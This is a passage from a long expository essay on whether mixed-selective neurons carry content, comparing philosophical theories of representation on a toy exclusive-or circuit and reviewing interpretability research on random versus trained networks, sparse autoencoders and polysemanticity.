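But the readout responds to a total from the whole layer, so perhaps what it consumes is the layer's pattern. The bee dance suggests a test, because changing the angle produces another dance that corresponds to another direction. With 1 for firing and 0 for silence, the exclusive-or layer produces four patterns:

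| Condition | Units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| *a* only | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| *b* only | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Switching unit 2 alone in any of these patterns produces one that the layer never produces with clean inputs, so the change corresponds to no change in the world. But switching on unit 4 in the "neither" pattern gives the pattern for "*b* only". By this test, unit 4 is a meaningful part of the pattern and unit 2 is not, although each fires for exactly one condition. In a large random layer, hardly any unit would pass, because moving from one condition to another changes many units at once.

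A defender could treat the single connection from unit 2 as the consumer, but then almost every cause would have a consumer, and Ramsey's complaint would apply again. Millikan's view therefore supports calling the layer's pattern a representation more clearly than it supports calling unit 2 one.

Burnston's *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* sets out the main elements of Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation. The system must have a task function, which is an outcome that it produces robustly because of natural selection, deliberate design or learning. An internal state represents a feature of the world if it stands in a relation to that feature, such as a correlation, and the system exploits the relation to carry out the task. Shea does not require one part of the system to read another. Even very recent learning can establish a task function, which matters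 for Kenyon cells because their wiring differs from fly to fly.

Unit 2 is correlated with both inputs being on from the start, but the circuit does not exploit this correlation until the readout has learned. How well the theory then applies depends on the surrounding units. If the other units are pure *a* and *b* units, the trained readout counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Interpreting unit 2 as "both are on" explains the subtraction. In the original layer, the readout adds "*a* is on" and "*b* alone is on" and subtracts "both are on". Unit 3 has a final weight of zero, so the readout doesn't exploit any of its correlations.

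In a layer of thousands of units, the equivalent description would have thousands of steps, such as "subtract 0.005 if both are on", and would be little more than a list of the weights. Since Shea wants contents to show how a system performs its task, his theory better supports assigning content to unit 2 in the small layer than to its counterpart in the large one.

### Measuring what the unit responds to

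In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence neuroscientists usually use to identify representations into four kinds. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about the feature, and specific to it if the feature explains most of the response's variability. It is invariant to other features if they make no difference to the response once we know the feature of interest. It is functional if later processes use the information it carries.

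The first three have formulas. Write *s* for the feature, *r* for the response and *n* for other features. *H* is entropy, a measure of how variable something is, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*)/*H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*)/*H*(*r*)

invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*)/*H*(*r* | *s*)

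where the vertical bar means "given that we know". With the four conditions equally likely, unit 2 has these values:

| Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether *a* is on | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| The exclusive-or of *a* and *b* | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Which of the four conditions holds | 0.41 | 1 |
| Whether both are on | 1 | 1 |

Pohl and colleagues state that a representation with mixed selectivity "will be specific only to the combination of these features". This is true of the unit if "specific" means fully specific, because *a* explains 38% of the variability in the unit's response and the combination explains all of it.

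As a response to *a*, the unit has zero invariance to *b*. For "both are on", the formula divides zero by zero, because a noiseless unit has no variability left to explain. Adding noise makes the measure more informative. Suppose the unit's threshold varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.3. The unit then fires on about 25% of trials with *b* alone, 5% with *a* alone, and almost none with neither. Its invariance for "both are on" is only about 0.83, because it still distinguishes between conditions that all count as "not both".

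None of these values changes when the readout learns, but functionality does. Functionality concerns causes, so the best test is to intervene. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating motion-sensitive neurons biased monkeys' reports towards the direction those neurons preferred. The equivalent here is to silence unit 2. This has no effect before training, but after training it raises the output with both inputs on from 0 to 1, so the readout computes "at least one input is on". The output's information about whether both inputs are on falls from 0.31 to 0.12 bits, and its information about the exclusive-or falls from 1 bit to 0.31.

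Someone might object that high scores are too easy to get. Unit 3 fires in every condition except *a* alone, so it has perfect sensitivity and specificity for the feature "anything but *a* alone". Every noiseless unit has perfect scores for some feature if we can define the feature to fit the unit. The functionality criterion rules out unit 3 because its final weight is zero, but any unit with a nonzero weight would pass.

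Pohl and colleagues focus on the opposite danger, leaving a feature out. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a neural response to colour can look like a response to ripeness. They present their four dimensions as a way to organise evidence and do not set a threshold score for counting a response as a representation. Their framework shows precisely what learning adds to unit 2, but it would not persuade Ramsey, because a firing pin is also sensitive, specific and functional.

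### Does the population carry the content?

A neuron's activity can be ambiguous and still carry information. When unit 2 fires, it identifies the condition completely, which gives an observer 2 bits. When it is silent, three conditions remain possible and the observer gains only 0.42 bits. Fusi and colleagues claim that a mixed-selective neuron's activity means nothing by itself, which would mean that unit 2 is not a representation either before or after training. Their claim fits the prefrontal neurons they had in mind, many of which respond to a large share of conditions, better than it fits a unit that responds to just one.

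Burnston makes a more developed case for the population. He argues against the idea that distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and pass them along in the order an algorithm requires. He finds this idea in Shea's theory and tests it against a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues.

Monkeys watched a field of coloured dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue told them whether to judge the direction of motion or the predominant colour, and they answered with an eye movement. Most recorded prefrontal cells responded to several of the four variables (motion, colour, context and choice), so the researchers looked for directions in the whole population's activity. They kept the 12 directions with the most variance and found an axis for each variable within the space spanned by those directions. Colour still changed the population's activity when the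 monkeys were judging motion, but it did not push the activity consistently towards one choice.

A recurrent network trained on the same task suggested how this could work. In each context, its activity moved along a line of stable states towards one choice or the other. In the motion context, a brief pulse of motion shifted the activity along the line, while the effect of a colour pulse faded. In the colour context, the effects were reversed.

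Shea describes the system as having one vehicle for the context and another for the stimulus, with motion and colour as two dimensions of the second. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count three vehicles, or one with three dimensions. The same cells carry all the variables, so no boundary between cells favours one division. Timing doesn't favour one either, because the population always has some position on every axis. Shea answers that treating context and stimulus as one vehicle would explain less. Burnston thinks this shows only that the division is useful to us, not that the brain has parts that match it.

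He still believes that there are vehicles. On his proposal, a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if two conditions hold:

- Variation in the things represented has distinct effects on the system's dynamics.
- Those effects result in the system fulfilling a task function.

A random layer can meet the first condition without training, if a single pass of activity counts as dynamics. In the exclusive-or layer, turning on *a* alone activates unit 1 and silences unit 3, while turning on *b* alone activates unit 4. But the untrained layer fails the second condition because it has no task. Once the readout has learned the task, both conditions hold for *a* and *b*, and overlapping patterns across the layer represent them.

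In the network that Mante and colleagues trained, learning changed the connections within the population, and Burnston says that such changes set up the space of activity. In a random expansion, learning never changes the layer, so the system has vehicles after training only if it includes the readout. Burnston doesn't discuss this case, but including the readout seems more sensible, since the layer could not fulfil the task without it.

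Burnston says that single cells with mixed selectivity cannot have univocal contents, meaning one definite content each. That is right about unit 2 if the candidates are "*a* is on" and "*b* is on", but his argument does not exclude "both are on", which the unit's firing matches exactly. He also allows that a correlation can ground information without being univocal.

He also stresses that every recorded cell contributes to the population's axes, but any analysis that starts from the activity of all the cells would give this result. For example, Unit 3 would contribute to the axes of the exclusive-or layer even though the trained readout ignores it. His argument is stronger for large populations, in which no single cell has much effect.

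### Conjunction, weighted sum or nothing

After training, unit 2 might represent that both inputs are on, that 0.6*a* + 0.9*b* exceeds 1.1, or nothing. The first two always agree when each input is either on or off, but they can differ when an input varies in strength. If *a* is on at double strength and *b* is off, the weighted sum is 1.2 and unit 2 fires. Unit 1 also fires, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. This is a mistake if the correct answer is still 1 because only one input is on.

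If the unit represents both inputs being on, the mistake happened because the unit misrepresented the situation. If it represents the weighted sum, it was correct and the mistake lies in how the readout used it. If it represents nothing, there was only a chain of causes that ended in a wrong answer. A pure receptor account has trouble describing the first possibility, because it takes the unit's content to be whatever the unit reliably responds to. Here that is "both are on, or *a* is very strong", so the unit is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

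For accounts based on learning, the unit's history should help determine what it represents. If the readout learned only from on-off inputs, "both are on" explains why lowering the output led to correct answers. The weighted sum describes what makes the unit fire, but it explains those answers only because, with such inputs, it exceeds the threshold when both are on.

Suppose instead that the strong *a* input had occurred during training as often as each of the other conditions. No weights would produce all five targets exactly, but with a small learning rate the delta rule would settle close to the best compromise. The outputs would be −0.33 for neither input, 1 for *a* alone, 1 for *b* alone, 0.33 for both and 0.67 for the strong *a*. A threshold of 0.5 would still classify all five conditions correctly. Unit 2's weight would shrink from −1 to −0.33, because the unit fires both when the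 two inputs are on and when *a* is strong, and lowering the output reduces the error in the first case but increases it in the second. Its remaining use would still fit "both are on" better than the disjunction.

An experimenter could look for this in a brain by varying the strength of each stimulus, silencing the cell, and checking which of the animal's errors disappear. The results would help choose between the conjunction and the weighted sum. They would not rule out the third candidate, because Ramsey could accept every measurement and still call the cell a relay.

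This would be harder for him if the cell took part in an internal model, for example by becoming active while the animal worked out what would happen if *a* and *b* occurred together. Unit 2 cannot do this, because it fires only when its inputs drive it. Frances Egan would consider the choice less important, since she treats content as a gloss that theorists add to a computational explanation to connect it with the behaviour they want to explain.

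The table applies each account to unit 2. "Inferred" marks a verdict about a case that the account's proponents have not discussed themselves.

| Account | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | No, at most a receptor (inferred) | No, a relay (stated for hidden units in general) |
| Dretske | No, it indicates "both are on" but has no job (inferred) | Yes, "both are on" (inferred) |
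| Millikan | No, it has no consumer (inferred) | Doubtful, because the readout uses the whole pattern (inferred) |
| Shea | No, the circuit does not exploit the correlation (inferred) | Yes in a small layer, doubtful in a large one (inferred) |
| Pohl and colleagues | Specific to the combination (stated for mixed selectivity in general) but not functional (inferred) | Specific to the combination and functional (inferred) |
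| Fusi and colleagues | Not by itself (stated for mixed-selective neurons in general) | Not by itself (stated for mixed-selective neurons in general) |
| Burnston | No, even the layer has no vehicles (inferred) | No single definite content (stated for mixed-selective cells in general), but the layer and readout together have vehicles for *a* and *b* (inferred) |

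## Hidden neurons in artificial networks, untrained and trained

In most of the circuits described so far, learning changed only the readout. Artificial networks usually train their hidden weights as well, by backpropagation, a method for calculating how a small change in any weight would affect the error. For the connection from input *j* to hidden unit *i*, the change at each step is

Δ*W*ᵢⱼ = η × (*t* − *y*) × *w*ᵢ × *f*′(*s*ᵢ) × *x*ⱼ

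where *f*′(*s*ᵢ) is the slope of the unit's nonlinearity at its current summed input, and the other symbols are those of the delta rule. The product of the error and the unit's outgoing weight is positive when more activity from the unit would have reduced the error. Training can therefore change what a unit responds to, although in some networks it hardly does.

### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call training lazy when it leaves the hidden units' responses largely unchanged, and rich (or feature learning) when it changes them substantially. Which happens depends partly on the size of the initial output weights.

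A network with two linear hidden units is enough to show this. Its inputs *a* and *b* vary independently around zero by equal amounts, and it is trained to output *a* whatever the value of *b*. Both hidden units start with a weight of 0 from *a* and 0.5 from *b*. Their output weights are equal and opposite, so the output is zero at first. The table shows where training ends if the steps are very small.

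| Initial output weights | Final output weights | Final weights from *a* | Final weights from *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −10 | 10.00 and −10.00 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.70 and −0.70 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both networks end up computing *a* exactly. In the first, large output weights magnify the hidden units' very small response to *a*. These units still respond ten times as strongly to the irrelevant input, *b*, as to *a*, so an experimenter who recorded only them would have trouble guessing the network's task. In the second, the hidden units have to change much more, and they become more sensitive to *a* than to *b*.

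In Ostojic and Fusi's review, the network that kept its random mixed selectivity while learning a context-dependent task was trained in the lazy regime. When the output weights start smaller, the units that carry each stimulus to the output become purely selective for it, and the group of units that contributes nothing shrinks. Both networks solve the task, and both need the same match between a unit's input and output weights, so the pure selectivity in this case is a by-product of the initial output weights.

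A lazy network behaves like a linear readout of a fixed set of functions, so it has a kernel limit closely analogous to that of random features. A network can also shift from lazy to rich training, and Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this shift can explain "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones.

### What fixed features cost

A large enough random layer can support any classification of a finite set of patterns even if its hidden weights are not trained, but the required size can make this impractical.

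In 1993, Andrew Barron compared networks with adjustable and fixed hidden units. He considered functions of *d* variables that are smooth in the sense that a weighted average of the frequencies they contain is bounded. If every weight is adjustable, some network with *n* sigmoid units can approximate such a function with a squared error of order 1/*n*, averaged over a bounded region. If the *n* hidden functions are fixed in advance and only the readout can change, the squared error is always at least of order 1/*n*^(2/*d*) for some function in the class.

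With ten input variables, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many units if they are adjustable, but can take 100,000 times as many if they are fixed. With 51 inputs, the number of odour channels in the fly, the factor for fixed units would be about 10²⁵.

Barron's lower limit applies to the hardest function in his class for a given set of fixed units, and other functions may be easy for the same units. Flies learn with only about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so they are presumably not learning the hardest functions. The favourable result for adjustable units shows that good hidden weights exist, but not that training will find them.

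Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir found in 2019 that even a single rectified linear unit, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, can be hard to approximate with random features. With Gaussian inputs, approximating some of these units well requires the number of features or the size of the readout weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Barron's result left open whether ordinary training can find the hidden weights, and more recent theory has begun to show that it can. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that gradient descent can find them for certain polynomials that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. With *d* inputs, *r* relevant directions and a polynomial of degree *p*, a kernel method needs on the order of *d*ᵖ examples, while their network needs about *d*²*r* + *dr*ᵖ. For 100 inputs, two relevant directions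 and degree four, the kernel method needs 100 million examples and the network about 22,000, ignoring constant factors. The network needs fewer because its hidden weights turn towards the relevant directions before the readout learns. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and requires the relevant directions to show up in the function's average curvature, so it would not cover, for example, an exclusive-or of many inputs.

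Feature learning is most valuable when the task depends on a small part of a large input, because most units in a random layer then encode input directions that are irrelevant to the task.

### Selective units in untrained vision networks

Random units can look surprisingly well suited to a task, so a unit that responds to something useful has not necessarily been trained.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in a deep vision network whose weights were still random. Each of these units responded most to images with a particular number of dots, largely regardless of the dots' size and arrangement. The researchers traced this tuning to earlier units whose responses simply rose or fell as dots were added. A random weighted sum of rising and falling responses can peak at an intermediate number.

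In the same year, Baek and colleagues, from the same group, reported face-selective units in untrained networks. A classifier trained on these units' responses could tell images with faces from images without them. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects, which makes it less likely that the network was specially prepared for faces. The networks had random weights but some built-in structure, because their designers had arranged the units in layers that apply the same filters across the whole image.

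Later work suggests that units selective for number before training may contribute little to what a network eventually learns. In 2023, Mistry and colleagues trained a network on number and found that training thoroughly reorganised its tuning. The units that were number-selective before training were not critical to the network's number representations afterwards.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem for the whole field. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. The error came from testing many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing a layer of 40,000 units carries the same risk, since about 400 will pass a test at the 1% level by chance.

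Correcting for the number of tests does not remove every false finding. In one demonstration from the paper, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple decoder could still tell positive from negative reviews at better than chance. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, but the untrained network does not use it to judge films. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and checking how much more the analysis finds in the trained network.

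### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Since about 2023, many researchers who study language models have looked for meaning in sparse autoencoders instead of in single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a layer's activity pattern *h* and re-expresses it using a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), followed by *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

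Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping *z* sparse. Researchers call the units of *z* features, and each feature's column of *W*_d gives its direction in the original activity space. The arrangement resembles a sparse expansion layer with a linear readout, except that its input weights are trained. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing, even where the model's own neurons respond to several.

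Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual measures of success depend on the language model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of models released for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on five versions of the model:

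- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the very start of training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token (a word or piece of a word)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For the largest model, this means roughly 262,000 features and an average coding level of about 0.01%.

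A large language model then wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen features, based on the text that most activated that feature. To score each description, the researchers gave the language model passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the marked tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained one, and only the control was near chance. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activity followed a similar pattern.

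The control suggests that an autoencoder can find easily described features in a random transformer because each word always enters with the same vector. The word "small", for example, produces a consistent pattern of activity, which the autoencoder can pick out as a feature that responds to one word. In the control, the same word enters as different noise each time, so there is no consistent pattern to find. Heap and colleagues also showed with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input, and possibly strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

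They found a clearer difference by measuring how many tokens activated each feature. Their measure, entropy, is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as the feature's activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. In a randomised version of the largest model, for instance, one feature near the end of the network still responded only to the word "tasks".

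The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate learning. The trained model stood out because it had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

The result may also depend on language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on games than in random ones. Single words carry a lot of meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces.

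### Random baselines in 2026

If a random language model can produce features that seem meaningful, a partly random autoencoder might too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but randomised parts of the autoencoders. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version had random input weights, so learning could change only the thresholds and the output weights. This version was in effect a random expansion of the language model's activity, with about 74,000 units.

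The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier could identify a concept from the best one or five features. The editing column gives scores for attempts to change one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
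|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random input weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical tests, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the paper's claim that the baselines match them is too strong. The trained autoencoders also gained more than the baselines from combining five features, so their advantage is larger for groups of features than for single ones.

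The version that came closest was also less random than it sounds, because its directions had plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that point, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with random input weights is a fairer test of random expansion. About 30% of its features had good descriptions, with scores above 0.7. This is far more than one might have guessed, but the trained autoencoder did much better, with an average score of 0.90.

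They also suspect that autoencoders train lazily. After 5% of training, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its feature directions had barely moved.

These comparisons depend on the quality of the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two widely used measures can get worse as an autoencoder trains, and that only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish between several similar autoencoders. Near-equal results may therefore mean that the measures aren't sensitive enough to detect a real difference. The description score was fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check it against known features because it needs real text.

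Reproducibility separates trained from random models better. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only their random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, which is practically impossible by chance in 768 dimensions. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer.

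When the experiment was repeated with a randomly initialised GPT-2, almost no features were stable, although features could still earn high description scores. One possible reason is that GPT-2 distinguishes about 50,000 tokens and these autoencoders had only 16,384 features, so each autoencoder might end up with a different selection of tokens. Stability is an imperfect guide to what the model learned because it also depends on the type of autoencoder. The results for the trained model also all came from the same GPT-2, so they do not show that training the language model again would produce the same features.

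The unstable features in the trained model tended to lie in a smaller subspace, and different autoencoders found nearly the same subspace. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of the true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but divided it along different axes each time. Similarly, a readout can give the same output after a change of axes.

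The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) concludes from this work that separate tests are needed to show whether a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, whether an experimenter can use it to change the sentiment of the model's output, and whether it plays a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment. A description of what activates a feature is mainly evidence about the first.

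### Single units and random directions

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers argued about whether the individual neurons of a trained network were special. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most activated each of several hidden units and found that the images for each unit often had something in common, such as a shape or a kind of object. They did the same for random directions in the layer's activity space, and those images seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

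This was a judgement by eye, and people are good at finding a common theme in a handful of pictures. In 2017, Bau and colleagues applied a stricter test by comparing where each unit was active in an image with labels marking objects, parts, textures and colours, then counting the units that matched a label well. When they rotated the axes of a trained layer at random, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell sharply. The rotation did not change the information available to a linear readout, so they concluded that a useful representation does not automatically have interpretable units.

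The axes of a hidden layer can matter because its nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activity before the nonlinearity gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Training may therefore align some useful distinctions with individual units more easily than with other directions.

Recent work on language models finds information in single dimensions too. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, examined the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They recorded only whether each dimension was positive or negative for a given token. For a typical concept, such as animals or professions, the best single dimension separated 50 example words from the rest of the vocabulary with a balanced accuracy of 85% to 88%. For random sets of 50 words, the best dimension's accuracy was usually below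 about 65%.

One dimension was not enough to change what the model did, however. The model became less likely to produce a concept's words only when the experimenters reversed the signs associated with that concept in roughly 200 to 500 dimensions together. Reversing a different set of dimensions had no effect. A single dimension in a trained model can therefore be quite informative while contributing only a small part of a collective effect. The accuracy figures also don't show that the model's own axes are better than others, because a randomly rotated set might do as well. Bau's rotation test addresses that question more directly.

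### Two origins of polysemantic neurons

Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. The most influential explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in 2022. They proposed that a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with others. This works if few features occur at the same time.

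In one example, five features share two hidden neurons. If the features are rare, training spaces their directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon. Suppose each output unit takes the hidden activity along its feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and sets negative results to zero. When one feature is present with a value of 1, its output is 0.69 and the others are zero, because its direction overlaps with the others by at most 0.31.

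The arrangement fails when two features that are not neighbours occur together. Their outputs both fall to zero, and the feature between them appears instead, with an output of 0.31. If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, such a pair occurs alone in about 3.6% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, the figure is 0.05%. The network makes a small number of errors but can store three extra features.

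If the first hidden neuron points along the first feature's direction, its weights for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. It responds to all five because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

Lecomte and colleagues described another route in 2023, which they called incidental polysemanticity. They showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random initial weights may happen to make the same neuron the strongest one for two features. Some kinds of training, such as those that penalise widespread activity, then strengthen whichever connections are already strongest, so the neuron keeps responding to both features.

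This is a version of the birthday problem. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, on average about five pairs will share a neuron, and the chance that no neuron is shared is only 0.6%. With 10,000 neurons, the average falls to about 0.5 pairs. Chance sharing declines gradually as the layer grows, whereas sharing due to a shortage of neurons should become unnecessary once there is a neuron for every feature. Widening a layer could therefore help to distinguish the two, if we knew how many features there were.

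The two explanations can both be true of the same network. Neither is needed for an untrained network, whose neurons are polysemantic because their weights are random. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) still gives superposition as the likely reason for many polysemantic neurons in language models. It also warns that a description of what activates a feature doesn't specify what suppressing the feature will change in the model.

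Polysemantic neurons have mixed selectivity, but mixing plays almost the opposite role in superposition from its role in random expansion. In random expansion, mixing adds dimensions. Superposition represents many features with fewer units, and mixing is a drawback of this compression. The hidden neurons in the pentagon only take weighted sums, so they have linear mixed selectivity and add no dimensions. An experimenter cannot determine from a neuron's irregular tuning which of these situations it is in, but it helps to know how many independent variables enter the layer and how many units are available to carry them.

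### The parallel with brain circuits

The output layer of a trained artificial network is usually a linear readout of mixed hidden units, and in that respect it resembles the fly's output neurons or a Purkinje cell. In a wide network trained in the lazy regime, the hidden units are also replaceable in much the same way as Kenyon cells.

The parallel does not hold under rich training, because the error also changes the hidden weights. Unit 2 of the exclusive-or layer, for example, fires when both inputs are on. It also fired by mistake when *a* was on at double strength and *b* was off, which lowered the output from 1 to 0. A readout that learns from this error can only reduce the unit's influence on the output. Suppose we replace the unit's hard threshold with a steep but smooth one, so that backpropagation can act on it. The error is positive because the output was too low, and the unit's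 outgoing weight is −1, so the rule reduces the unit's input weight from *a* and raises its threshold. Lowering the weight from 0.6 to below 0.55 would stop the mistake even with the threshold still at 1.1, and the unit would still fire when both inputs were on.

After that change, the unit responds to the conjunction partly because responding to anything else led to errors. On Dretske's account, learning can recruit a state because of what it already indicates. Rich training also changes what the state indicates to suit the task. This is a better reason to describe the unit as a detector of "both are on" than its random tuning was. Ramsey could still call it a relay, since explaining how a relay came to be well adjusted does not make it a representation.

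This kind of explanation does not fit every tuned unit in a trained network. The lazy network's hidden units kept responding strongly to *b*, which was useless to it, and in incidental polysemanticity an accident of the starting weights can persist throughout training. In an artificial network, researchers can check whether a unit's tuning is left over from its starting weights by comparing its weights before and after training, or by retraining the network from a different random start.

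Neuroscientists can rarely do either. Some brain circuits probably resemble the rich case more than the lazy one, since selectivity in the monkey prefrontal cortex changed as the animals learned the exclusive-or rule, but those recordings could not follow any one neuron through the change. Kenyon cells are simpler. A Kenyon cell that responds to vinegar does so because of the projection neurons its claws happened to reach, and nothing the fly later learns about vinegar will change those connections.
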